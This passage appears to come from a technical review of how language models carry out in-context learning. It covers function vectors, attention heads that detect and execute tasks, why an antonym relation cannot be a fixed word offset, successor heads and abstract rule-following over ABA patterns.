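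The simplest network they tried links each input to its own answer, and links every answer and the query to the last separator (a tab in their prompts, a colon in the example here). It therefore processes each pair separately. A larger network also links each input to the next input and each answer to the next answer. The table shows accuracy with ten examples.

| Task | All links | Pairs read separately | Neighbouring pairs linked |
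|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Past tenses | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Athletes' sports | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Country capitals | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Capitalisation | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.94 |

Reading the pairs separately was almost enough for copying and past tenses, but accuracy on the last two tasks roughly halved. Accuracy on capitalisation fell even further in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, to 16% and 34% respectively. These larger models lost only about ten percentage points on naming capitals.

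The researchers therefore describe two stages. During contextualisation, mostly in the lower half of the layers, each pair takes in information from earlier pairs. During aggregation, mostly in the middle and upper layers, the last position combines the information from the pairs. For each task, most of the ten strongest function-vector heads worked in the aggregation stage, on the links from the answers to the last separator.

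### What each position passes on

Bakalova and colleagues tested what the answers send to the last position by replacing the answers' keys and values with those from other prompts. Keys and values from other correct pairs didn't hurt performance, so the particular words don't matter. Those from pairs with a wrong answer of the right type, such as "France: London", made the model fail on four of the five tasks. The answer's position therefore already contains the answer's relation to its input when the last position reads it.

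The exception was naming athletes' sports, where the model kept more than 90% of its accuracy even when the examples paired athletes with the wrong sports.

The links between pairs mainly carry information about what kind of word to expect. In the country-capital task, replacing the earlier countries with other countries didn't hurt performance, but replacing them with random words did. In the capitalisation task with three examples, accuracy was 81% when the replacement answers were also capitalised words and 56% when they were not. Without information about the kind of word to expect, the model more often copied a word.

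If antonyms work in the same way, information moves through the example prompt as follows:

| Position | What it takes in from earlier positions |
|---|---|
| cold | "hot", which gives the relation between the two words |
| up | the kind of word the first input was |
| down | "up", and the kind of word the first answer was |
| big | the kind of word the inputs are |
| last colon | the relation, from "cold" and "down", and the word "big" |

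Each row is based on interventions on tasks other than antonyms. Antonyms should resemble the four tasks that failed with mismatched pairs, because the kinds of word in a pair don't determine how they are related. For example, "hot: warm" and "hot: cold" both pair two adjectives, but only the second is a pair of opposites. The experiments also don't explain how the heads and MLPs at "cold" detect that it is the opposite of "hot", since the researchers tracked positions and did not interpret individual components.

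### Features that detect a task and features that execute it

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) found a similar division among features, and their tasks did include antonyms. They trained sparse autoencoders on Gemma 1 2B, an earlier model with 18 layers, and used prompts with arrows, such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →".

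They first tried to split task vectors, which they obtained by averaging the residual stream at the arrows. The autoencoder returned more than ten features for a typical vector, most of them irrelevant. The researchers therefore adjusted the amounts θ of the features to minimise

loss = L_task(θ) + λ Σ |θ_i|

where L_task is the model's loss on prompts without examples when the researchers add the rebuilt vector, and λ sets the penalty for using many features. Across several models, this removed 50% to 80% of the features and kept the vector's effect.

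Some of the remaining features were execution features, which are most active just before the model has to carry out a task. In prompts with examples, 89.8% of their total activation was on arrows. The researchers then found detection features, which are active just after the task has been completed in a text. For these, 96.8% of the activation was on the example answers.

The main execution feature for antonyms is active on "and" in the phrase "hot and cold", before "cold" appears. One of the texts that most strongly activate the matching detection feature has "Upper Zone" followed by "Lower Zone". In the antonym circuit, an attention feature connects detection at the example answers to execution at the arrow.

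The evidence so far is correlational, because it only describes where the features are active. The researchers also changed the features directly to test their effects. Adding a single execution feature to prompts without examples usually improved one task and sometimes closely related ones. Removing a task's detection feature from prompts with examples made that task's execution feature much less active. This happened for all the tasks tested, including antonyms, except naming a person's profession and forming "-ing" verbs, where the links between detection and execution features were unusually weak.

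The researchers kept all attention patterns fixed during the removal test, so the test measures what heads carry over from the answers, but not whether detection features also attract attention to the answers. The circuits were also incomplete. The search covered only layers 10 to 17, and even with 500 nodes, the circuits recovered only about 60% of the model's performance on average, measured from a baseline with every node removed.

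Patching on a very different task identified the same two locations. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), researchers gave Gemma-2 9B sums whose answers were one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. The important activations were at the example answers, in layers 35 and 38, and at the last equals sign, in layers 32, 36 and 39.

### Adding up the pairs

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied the pooling step, mainly in Gemma-2 2B. They built a function vector from a single prompt instead of an average over many. They then let the last position attend only to the query and one example at a time, which gave a separate vector v_i for each example. The full vector was close to a weighted sum:

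v ≈ w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_n v_n

On average, the sum and the real vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Part of this similarity follows from the architecture, since a head's output is a weighted sum of what it reads at each position. But the researchers fitted one set of weights to a whole batch of prompts, so each weight depends on an example's position in the prompt, not its words.

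Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vector from "hot: cold" is (2, 1) and the vector from "up: down" is (4, −1). The first number is the amount of "opposite" and the second is specific to the pair. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the sum is (3.2, −0.2), so the shared part remains and the parts specific to each pair nearly cancel.

Wang and colleagues also added the sum to prompts without examples, since a good fit does not show that the sum works. It recovered most of the real vector's effect on accuracy.

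*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* reaches a related conclusion from theory, that a task vector acts like one new example made by combining the original ones. The proof covers simplified transformers with linear attention. Cancellation may also explain why, in *From Compression to Expression* (2025), task vectors from different prompts for the same task became more alike as the number of examples grew, while those for different tasks moved further apart. With no examples, the two tasks compared had the same vector.

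### One pair, wrong pairs and ambiguous pairs

The two-stage account is weakest when there is only one example. In that case, Gemma-2 2B named 80% of capitals correctly with all links intact, 23% without any link between the example's input and the query, and 46% with that link restored. For past tenses, the corresponding figures were 62%, 27% and 31%. Some of the missing information seems to pass through the earlier separators, because cutting only their links reduced accuracy to 62% on capitals and 41% on past tenses. With ten examples, the same cut had little effect on accuracy.

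Wrong pairs can still help if the model needs only to identify the kinds of words being paired, such as athletes and sports. Bakalova and colleagues suggest that this is why in-context learning sometimes works despite wrong labels.

Bakalova and colleagues made some example pairs ambiguous by using verbs such as "put" and "spread", whose past tense is the same as the present. "Put: put" fits both the past-tense task and copying. With seven such pairs among ten, the full model still got 95% right. When the model read the pairs separately, accuracy fell to 56%, and most errors were copies of the query. With two ambiguous pairs out of three, the full model got only 66% right.

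Earlier pairs could help by passing the past-tense rule from a clear pair to an ambiguous one, or by changing a clear pair so that it outweighs the ambiguous ones. To find out which, the researchers replaced what the last position reads from one type of pair with activations from a prompt that contained only ambiguous or only clear pairs.

| Pairs replaced | With activations from an all-ambiguous prompt | With activations from an all-clear prompt |
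|---|---|---|
| The 7 ambiguous pairs | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| The 3 clear pairs | 0.02 | 0.46 |

Accuracy without any replacement was 0.90 in this circuit. The ambiguous pairs made little difference. The 0.46 result is more surprising because the clear pairs still showed the past tense correctly in that case, although they had been processed without any ambiguous neighbours. A clear pair therefore needs to take in information from its ambiguous neighbours to outweigh them.

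This test replaced keys and values together, so it doesn't show whether a clear pair gets more attention or passes on different information. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues blocked attention between pairs, which gave them activations without contextualisation. They then built function vectors from all four combinations of blocked or normal queries and keys with blocked or normal values. Normal queries and keys gave the most consistent gains, particularly in ambiguous prompts, while the effect of the values varied more.

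The function-vector heads attended more to clear pairs even when attention between pairs was blocked. Swapping in keys from the other type of pair removed this preference, so the keys caused it. Contextualisation strengthened the preference further. In ordinary prompts, the heads instead favoured the most recent examples, and with ten examples contextualisation spread their attention more evenly.

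These prompts mix pairs that fit two tasks with pairs that fit only one, so the past tense rule fits them all. They don't test what the model does when no single rule fits every pair, as when half are antonyms and half are synonyms.

### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

A model that sees film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" must infer both that the answer has to be one of these two labels and which label goes with which kind of review. Researchers call the first "task recognition" and the second "task learning". In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for separate heads that perform each one.

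They score a head by its output a at the last position. Each label y has an output vector u_y, which the model uses to compute that label's logit, and P projects onto the space that these vectors span:

recognition score = ‖P a‖

learning score = average over wrong labels y′ of a · (u_correct − u_y′), divided by ‖P a‖

Suppose the two labels have perpendicular output vectors of length 1. A head that writes 3 units of each has a recognition score of 4.2 and a learning score of 0. A head that writes 1 unit of the correct label and none of the other scores 1 on both.

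The main results come from Llama 3 8B, with eight examples per prompt and seven classification datasets. The researchers removed the top 3% of either recognition heads or learning heads and measured how often the model answered with any label from the prompt, right or wrong. Removing the recognition heads reduced this share from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the learning heads reduced it by only about 10%, but accuracy fell by about 30%.

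They also changed the prompts. When they scrambled the letters of the example texts, there was no mapping left to learn, so removing the learning heads made almost no difference, but removing the recognition heads was still very harmful. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", the pattern was roughly reversed.

Recognition heads attended more to the example labels, and learning heads attended more to the query. Function-vector heads also attend to example answers, which suggests that they belong with the recognition heads, though this evidence is correlational. In prompts without examples, adding the outputs of recognition heads restored classification accuracy much better than adding those of learning heads. The learning heads' outputs worked better when the task was to write a positive or negative review.

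The distinction only partly fits antonyms. The antonym task has no short list of permitted answers, and a model has already learned in training that "small" is the opposite of "big". The examples need to show which learned relation to use, which is a broader kind of recognition than identifying a set of labels. An antonym head that attends to "big" and promotes "small" might count as a learning head by this score, although it applies a relation learned in training.

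A model does have to learn the mapping when the labels are meaningless. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) labelled sentences of one class "foo" and those of another "bar", and traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters processed them. About twenty heads in the middle layers write each sentence's class at the position of its label. At the end of the prompt, about ninety later heads compare the query's class with these stored classes and copy the labels where the classes match.

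The stored class works as a key and the label as a value. Replacing one of six example sentences with a sentence of the other class reduced the odds of the original answer by a factor of about 18, or 2.87 on a logarithmic scale. Patching only the keys at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 2.35 of the 2.87. Substituting a different sentence of the same class changed the result by only 0.08.

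Here the later heads attend to examples that resemble the query. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) had already proposed this for text classification. In that study, however, most heads copied labels almost at random, and only a minority attended to the correct labels.

Bakalova and colleagues found no such search in their five tasks. When they replaced the queries or the keys on the links from the answers to the last position with those from other correct prompts, accuracy barely changed. The difference probably comes from the tasks, since the model only has to find "Foo" in the prompt, whereas no earlier answer is the right one for "big".

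In Gao and Gao's models, the search also depends on a signal that some label has appeared twice. Without it, the later heads attend to the start of the prompt and favour no label. If the same signal controls these heads in antonym prompts, they should stay inactive after "hot: cold, up: down, big:", because no answer repeats.

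## Why the antonym vector is not an offset between words

An offset is a fixed difference between the vectors of two related words. The idea comes from word2vec, a 2013 method by Mikolov and colleagues that gives every word a single vector learned from text. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) recounts its best-known result: subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", add the vector for "woman", and the closest word to the result is "queen". In the same way, the step from "walk" to "walker" leads from "swim" to "swimmer". If a and b are the vectors for the first and second words of a pair, the relation is the offset

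v = b − a

and v is roughly the same for every pair.

Todd and colleagues argue that the antonym vector can't just be the offset from a word to its opposite. Function vectors do resemble offsets, because researchers add one fixed vector for each relation in both cases. But an antonym offset would also have to lead from the opposite back to the word, and one fixed vector can't do both.

### Taking the same step twice

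Suppose that adding v turns any word's vector into the vector of its opposite. Then

hot + v = cold

cold + v = hot

Putting the first equation into the second gives hot + 2v = hot, so 2v = 0 and v is zero. The first equation then makes "hot" and "cold" the same vector, which is wrong because they are different words.

The argument depends on three assumptions: v is the same for both words, a word has the same vector as an input and as an output, and the only operation is addition. A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Let the first coordinate represent a word's place on the temperature scale and the second indicate that it describes temperature, so that hot = (1, 1) and cold = (−1, 1).

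| Operation | "hot" becomes | "cold" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Add the offset (−2, 0) | (−1, 1), which is "cold" | (−3, 1), which is neither word |
| Flip the sign of the first coordinate | (−1, 1), which is "cold" | (1, 1), which is "hot" |

An approximate offset doesn't work either. Word2vec arithmetic only requires the result to be closer to the right word than to any other. For "hot" + v to be closer to "cold" than to "hot", v must cover more than half the distance from "hot" to "cold". Turning "cold" into "hot" would require the same v to cover more than half the distance in the opposite direction, which is impossible for a single vector.

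The same reasoning applies to longer cycles. An offset v for "the next day" would have to return to Monday after seven steps, so 7v = 0 and therefore v = 0. Todd and colleagues extracted function vectors for "next item" and "previous item" from prompts that mixed days, months, letters and numbers. With the "next item" vector, GPT-J answered "Monday" to "Sunday", "January" to "December" and "a" to "z". Without it, the model repeated the input. With the "previous item" vector, it answered "Sunday" to "Monday" and "December" to "January". These are selected examples, and the accuracy figures for the two tasks combine cycles with sequences that never return to the start.

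### What could turn each word into the other

The argument does not rule out a linear map, which multiplies a word's vector by a matrix and could, for example, flip the sign of the first coordinate. An attention head adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so to flip that sign it would have to add (−2, 0) for "hot" and (2, 0) for "cold". A linear map therefore amounts to an offset that depends on the word, and antonym heads with eigenvalues near −1 may produce such an offset.

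Since the function vector is the same for every word, the later computation that combines it with the word in the prompt can't be linear. If the later layers only multiplied the stream by a matrix A, the result would be

A(w + v) = Aw + Av

where w is the word's vector. The contribution of the function vector, Av, would again be the same for "hot" and "cold", and the argument about taking the step twice would apply to it.

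Attention is one way around this. Adding v at the last position changes the query there, so a head that would not have attended to "big" may now do so and write "small". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "opposite" features at the end of the prompt help direct heads to the word "petit". Todd and colleagues infer that their vectors trigger a later nonlinear computation, but they did not identify which components perform it.

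A model could also get around the argument by using different vectors for a word as a query and as an answer. There is some sign of this in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026), which plotted token vectors from six models doing the antonym task. Queries, separators and answers formed separate clusters. With separate vectors, the step from a query to an answer doesn't have to lead back, so these two equations can both hold for a nonzero v:

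cold_answer = hot_query + v

hot_answer = cold_query + v

However, models can copy words too. If copying were also an offset, u, between the same two sets of vectors, then hot_answer = hot_query + u and cold_answer = cold_query + u. Subtracting within each pair of equations gives

antonyms: cold_answer − hot_answer = hot_query − cold_query

copying: hot_answer − cold_answer = hot_query − cold_query

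Separate vectors could make antonyms an offset only if copying used a different mechanism or different vectors. Otherwise, the difference between the two answers would have to equal its own negative, so the answers would be identical.

### Decoding the vector into words

A function vector could also work by raising the probability of a fixed set of words. Todd and colleagues looked for such words by converting the vectors from GPT-J into logits with the model's final matrix. The vector for capitals gave "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and the vector for plurals gave plural nouns. The vector for French translation gave mostly meaningless fragments.

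The top five words for the antonym vector were "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy". They suggest reversal, but few of them are the opposite of any common word, and promoting them would not help the model answer "big" with "small".

To test whether the decoded words were enough to explain the original vector's effect, the researchers optimised two kinds of new vector. One almost exactly matched the original's probabilities for its top 100 words, and the other did the same for all 50,000 or so tokens. The table shows zero-shot accuracy after adding each vector.

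| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalisation | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country capitals | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tenses | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For antonyms, the top 100 words account for almost none of the effect. Capitals are the main exception, perhaps because promoting capital cities in general is a large part of that task. However, both results for capitals varied by at least 15 percentage points between runs.

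The last column is harder to interpret. Todd and colleagues stress that even the vectors rebuilt from all tokens perform worse than the originals, but the rebuilt vector recovers about four-fifths of the original accuracy for antonyms and nearly all of it for French. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so a complete list of token scores nearly determines the vector itself. A vector that matches the whole list may simply be a good copy of the original, including whatever triggers the later computation, so its accuracy does not show that the original works by promoting words.

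A more direct test compared the words a vector decodes to with the words it makes the model more likely to output. When the query was "static", the antonym vector raised the log probability of "evolving" by 4.0, "flexible" by 3.8 and "dynamic" by 3.7. The log probabilities of the decoded words "counterpart" and "lesser" changed by less than 0.5. Similarly, when the query was "South Africa", the vector for capitals raised the log probability of "Pretoria" (its first token) by 4.7 and of "London" by only 1.3, although "London" was among the vector's top decoded words. The later layers evidently use the vector to select answers that fit the query.

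### Why the vector fails in late layers

The effect of adding a function vector drops sharply about two-thirds of the way through the network and is close to zero in the last layers. The drop is steepest in the largest models. Todd and colleagues take this as evidence against an offset, because the residual stream would carry an offset added at any layer to the output.

An antonym vector added at the last layer must fail. Leaving aside layer normalisation, it changes the gap between the logits for "cold" and "hot" by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. A vector that favours "cold" when the query is "hot" therefore also favours it when the query is "cold". Capitals are a better test, because a late vector could raise the scores of all capital cities while information about the country determines which one scores highest. The vector for capitals also fails in late layers, so its effect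 must depend on computation in earlier layers.

The drop could occur even if this computation were linear. The middle layers might only convert the vector into another fixed offset that the final matrix can decode, and a vector added after those layers would not be converted. This remains possible for capitals, but the cyclic argument rules it out for antonyms, because the converted vector would still be the same for both words.

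Other interventions also weaken with depth. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* that replacing the state of one subject, such as Miles Davis, with that of another no longer changed GPT-J's answer in deep layers. They suggest that other positions had already read the original subject by then. Similarly, a function vector added in a late layer may arrive after the relevant heads have read the query word.

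### Relations that behave like offsets

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that adding a vector, usually from an MLP, does play a key part in how models compute some relations. They studied capital cities, uppercasing and past tenses in models from 124 million to 176 billion parameters. Todd and colleagues point out that these added vectors, unlike function vectors, have their largest effect in later layers and little or none in early ones.

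None of the three relations has to map an output back to its input. The capital task maps "Poland" to "Warsaw", but it never takes "Warsaw" as an input. The offset can therefore be the same vector for every country, and the country's own vector can determine which city the model names. For example, if Poland is (3, 0), Warsaw (3, 1), China (−3, 0) and Beijing (−3, 1), adding (0, 1) to either country gives its capital.

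*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) develops a theory of this kind, in which an answer's vector is the sum of a part for the task and a part for the particular answer. Adding the task part to a query word's vector gives the answer, provided that the word's vector already contains the answer part. The vector for "Poland" may well contain something specific to Warsaw. But for antonyms, "hot" would already have to point more strongly to "cold" than to itself, and "cold" more strongly to "hot", so adding the task vector would contribute nothing to the reversal.

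Offsets also work better in some parts of the residual stream than in the whole stream. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) passed word vectors through the OV matrices of either concept induction heads or token induction heads before adding and subtracting them. The concept heads gave better results for capitals and for family words such as "king" and "queen". For capitals, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model itself was when given five examples. The token heads gave better results for changes in spelling, such as "quick" to "quickly". Noun plurals worked with either kind of head, but plural verb forms worked only with token heads, possibly because these forms have more to do with agreement than with meaning.

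Poor results from raw hidden states are therefore weak evidence against an offset, since irrelevant parts of the vectors can hide it. For antonyms, though, an offset fails even in the relevant part. If the matrix L selects that part, then L·hot + v = L·cold and L·cold + v = L·hot again give 2v = 0, so "hot" and "cold" would have to be identical in the part of the stream that the model uses to tell them apart.

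### Relations as linear maps

Hernandez and colleagues tested the more general idea that a relation is a matrix plus an offset:

o ≈ β W_r s + b_r

Here s is the state at the last token of the subject in an intermediate layer, o is the final state from which the model predicts the answer, and r is the relation. Each entry of W_r measures how much one coordinate of o changes when one coordinate of s changes slightly. The researchers averaged these sensitivities over eight examples, then multiplied the averages by a constant β (2.25 for GPT-J) because the averages alone underestimated the real changes.

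They judged each map by its faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which it predicted the same first token as the full model. The 47 relations included facts about people, superlatives and antonyms. For 48% of the relations, the map's prediction matched the model's on more than half of the subjects. The average faithfulness in GPT-J was 59%. With β set to 0, the map's output did not depend on the subject, but faithfulness was still 17% because some relations have only a few possible answers.

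The researchers also tried an offset alone, o ≈ s + b. It was less faithful than the full map in every group of relations, including the linguistic group that contains antonyms. By inverting a map, they could also edit the subject's state so that GPT-J gave a different answer, for example that Miles Davis played the guitar. This succeeded 81% of the time on average, so the maps capture something that affects the model's predictions.

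A linear map can handle antonyms in both directions, as the two-dimensional example shows, but that doesn't mean the function vector contains the map. For a stream of d dimensions, a general matrix has d² entries, while a vector has only d. So the matrix must come mostly from the model's weights, though the vector could help determine which of many possible maps the later layers apply.

Many relations don't fit a linear map. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method reproduced its answers in more than 6% of cases. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that faithfulness, the share of the model's answers that a linear map reproduces, also varied widely in OLMo-3-7B, from 7.5% for people's fathers to 87.5% for country capitals. They then estimated what the model was ready to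 output about each subject after the neutral phrase "is known for", which names no relation. The higher this estimate ranked the model's eventual answer, the higher faithfulness tended to be, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations.

That suggests a relation looks linear largely because the subject's vector already contains the answer prominently. Capitals are an example, since a country's capital is one of the things it is known for. The study left out relations between adjectives, for which its neutral phrase makes no sense, so it doesn't show whether the vector for "big" contains "small" in the same way.

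### Arithmetic on functions

Function vectors can sometimes be combined by addition and subtraction, even though they aren't offsets between words. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and built a vector for naming the capital of the last country from three simpler ones:

last capital = last item + first capital − first item

This applies the word2vec parallelogram to tasks instead of words. The table compares the combined vector with one extracted directly from examples of the full task. Accuracy covers all queries, including those that GPT-J gets wrong when given examples.

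| Task on the last item | Ten examples | Direct vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Capitalisation | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

For capitals, the combined vector did better than the examples themselves. This may be because the model chooses an item and transforms it in separate operations, so each can have its own vector. But the method barely worked for antonyms in GPT-J. In Llama 2 70B, the combined vector reached 0.47 on antonyms, compared with 0.43 for the direct vector and 0.67 for ten examples, so GPT-J's difficulty with the task was probably part of the problem.

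### Mappings that one vector may be unable to carry

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* derives a limitation from its claim that a task vector acts like a single combined example. In the paper's simplified transformer, one example with input x and output y gives the estimate W = y xᵀ, up to a constant. This matrix has rank one, so every output it produces is a multiple of y.

A rank-one matrix can swap two vectors only if they are equal or exact opposites. All its outputs lie on one line, so if it turns p into q and q into p, then q = c·p for some number c. Swapping twice must restore p, so c² = 1 and c is 1 or −1. The paper therefore predicts that task vectors can copy a word's vector or reverse it but can't represent other two-way mappings.

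The researchers tested this in Llama-7B with prompts such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the model has to switch the case of each letter. They compared prompting the model with ten examples to using a task vector, on each one-way task and on a two-way version that mixed the directions.

| Pairs | One way, examples | One way, vector | Two ways, examples | Two ways, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
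| Lower and upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English and Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Present and "-ing" form | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Present and past tense | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

Letters show this most clearly, because the model still answered perfectly when given examples, but with the vector it often produced the right letter with the wrong capitalization. In the other rows, the model also did worse with examples, so the task vector is not the only source of difficulty. Copying and antonyms were the two notable exceptions, as the theory predicts.

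Antonyms fit the theory imperfectly. The vectors for "hot" and "cold", (1, 1) and (−1, 1), are not exact opposites because they share the second coordinate, and the matrix that swaps them has rank two. The theory applies to them only if the relevant computation uses little besides the coordinate that differs, which high accuracy on antonyms does not establish.

A strict rank-one limit would also rule out tasks that the vectors perform well. A matrix whose outputs are all multiples of one vector could not translate a list of different words, yet the task vector translated from English to French with 84% accuracy. Such a matrix also could not map each day of the week to the next, which GPT-J seems to do with the next-item vector. Much of the mapping must therefore come from the trained model's weights. Perhaps a vector can select "opposite" because the model learned opposites as one relation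 in training, while switching case requires the model to choose between two relations it learned separately.

The researchers tried to overcome the limit by inserting a different task vector at every arrow of a prompt that also contained examples. In Llama-13B, this raised accuracy on the two-way tasks in every setting, but only by 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points over inserting a single vector. With four examples, accuracy was 67.2% without any vector, 70.4% with one and 72.5% with several.

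## Sequence rules, from successors to ABA patterns

A sequence rule determines the next item in a list from the order or arrangement of the items before it. Some rules require knowledge about the items, so a model can continue "Monday, Tuesday" only if it has learned the order of the days. Other rules depend only on where items repeat. After "lamp river lamp, tree stone", for example, the next word should be "tree".

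### Heads that move one step along a sequence

A successor head is an attention head whose OV circuit maps an item in an ordered sequence to the next item, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "3" to "4". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found such heads by running lists of tokens through every head's weights, a method that the LessWrong post later adapted for antonyms. They used eight sequences: the numbers 1 to 200, number words up to "twenty", "first" to "tenth", days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and the letters of the alphabet. For each token t, they computed

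logits = W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E t)

where W_E t is the token's embedding, MLP₀ is the model's first MLP and W_U is the matrix that produces logits. A head passes the test for "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. Its successor score is the share of tokens for which it passes, and a successor head must score above one half. A head that picked days at random would pass one time in seven, and for numbers its chances would be far lower.

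Gould and colleagues found successor heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Not every model had one. GPT-2 Large, for example, did not. In Pythia-1.4B, head 0 in layer 12 scored eight times as high as the next best head.

The head appears to compute the successor itself rather than pass on a result from the first MLP. When the researchers decoded the MLP's output into a next-token prediction without the head, the successor was the top prediction less than 1% of the time. The predictions were mostly common continuations, such as "time" after "first" and "morning" after "Sunday".

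### A shared code for position

One head can handle months, days and numbers because the model partly represents an item's place in its sequence separately from the sequence it belongs to. If "February" is "second" plus "month", and "Monday" is "first" plus "day", then combining "second" with "day" should give "Tuesday". Gould and colleagues trained two matrices, P_index and P_sequence, to split the vectors in this way:

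x(Tuesday) ≈ P_index x(February) + P_sequence x(Monday)

On token pairs held out of training, the combined vector always decoded to the right item. It also worked for most Roman numerals up to XII, although the training data contained none. The main exceptions were I, V and X, which are also letters. The matrix treated "V" as 22, its place in the alphabet.

The successor head did worse with these combined vectors. It produced the right next item for 90% of the held-out pairs but only 12.5% of the Roman numerals. The head must therefore respond to something in the vectors that doesn't affect which item they decode to.

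The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to look for smaller parts of the number code. For each number, they identified the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the next number. The most important feature for 13 was usually also the most important for 3, 23, 33 and other numbers ending in 3. On average, 58.5% of the numbers with the same last digit shared their most important feature. This gave ten "mod-10" features, one for each digit. When the researchers passed only the feature for 3 through the successor head, the head promoted numbers ending in 4.

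Gould and colleagues found separate evidence for this code with a linear probe. They trained the probe to read the last digit of numerals, then tested it on number words, months, days and other tokens that were not in its training data. It gave the right position for 94 of 102 tokens, such as 2 for "February".

They could also change an item's position by swapping features. In the formula

x(fifth) − k f₅ + k f₇

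f₅ and f₇ are the features for 5 and 7, and k sets their strength. The result made the head promote "eighth" instead of "sixth". When the new digit was higher than the old one, such swaps worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. Swaps to a lower digit mostly failed, because the head favours items that come after the correct answer over items that come before it. The ten features do not have this bias, so the head must also use other numerical information. The swaps didn't work for days or letters at all. The mod-10 features therefore help to explain how the head gets from 3 to 4, but not how it gets from Monday to Tuesday.

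Todd and colleagues observed a similar asymmetry in how models behave. Given examples, GPT-J and the Llama 2 models usually named the next item in a sequence more accurately than the previous one. Neither group tested whether successor heads cause the asymmetry.

The successor head in Pythia-1.4B has several functions in ordinary text. Gould and colleagues measured how much the head reduced the model's loss on 128 passages. About 38% of the reduction came from cases where it promoted a successor. In other cases it completed acronyms, copied earlier tokens or promoted a later item that was not the immediate successor. In all 64 numbered-list prompts tested, it contributed more to the correct next number or letter than any other head.

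### Rules over arbitrary words

In an ABA sequence the third item repeats the first, and in an ABB sequence it repeats the second. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama 3 70B learns these rules from examples. Each prompt contained two complete triples and the first two words of a third, as in "lamp^river^lamp, cup^door^cup, tree^stone^". The researchers chose the words at random and used new ones in each example, so associations between words could not reveal the rule. The model gave the right word 95% of the time.

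A literal induction head would not find "tree", because neither query word has occurred before. Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of heads solve the task together:

| Heads | Layers | Where they write | What they attend to | What they write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | early | third word of each example | the earlier copy of that word | its role, A or B |
| Symbolic induction | middle | last separator | third word of each example | the role that comes next |
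| Retrieval | late | last separator | the query word with that role | the word itself |

At the second "lamp", a symbol abstraction head matches the first "lamp". According to the hypothesis, it then writes the match's position in the triple but not the word itself, so its output is about the same at the second "cup". Symbolic induction heads work like induction heads, but with roles instead of tokens. They resemble the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that match the first item of one list with the first item of another, except that they pass on a role instead of copying an item. Retrieval heads then find the word in the query that has the predicted role.

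To separate roles from words, Yang and colleagues patched activations between pairs of prompts like these (shown with one example each):

| Prompt | Rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| lamp river lamp, tree stone | ABA | tree |
| river lamp lamp, stone tree | ABB | tree |

Both prompts have the same answer, and both examples end in "lamp". If a head in the second prompt writes the rule, copying its output into the first should make the model apply ABB there and answer "stone". Neither prompt has that answer, so a head that merely carried the answer over would not produce it. The score for a head is

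[logit(stone) − logit(tree)] with the patch − [logit(stone) − logit(tree)] without it

This test identified the first two groups of heads at the positions in the table. To find retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule and swapped the two query words, so a patch should carry over a word instead of a role.

The heads' attention largely matched the hypothesis, and for the first two groups it was more focused in the second example than in the first. Ablation showed that the model needs all three groups. As the researchers removed the highest-scoring heads of any one group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same result.

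The roles are not completely abstract. Yang and colleagues compared the heads' outputs across prompts in which the same words had different roles. Outputs from the first two groups of heads were similar mainly when the roles matched, but also retained some information about the words. The model therefore seems to carry out the three steps only approximately.

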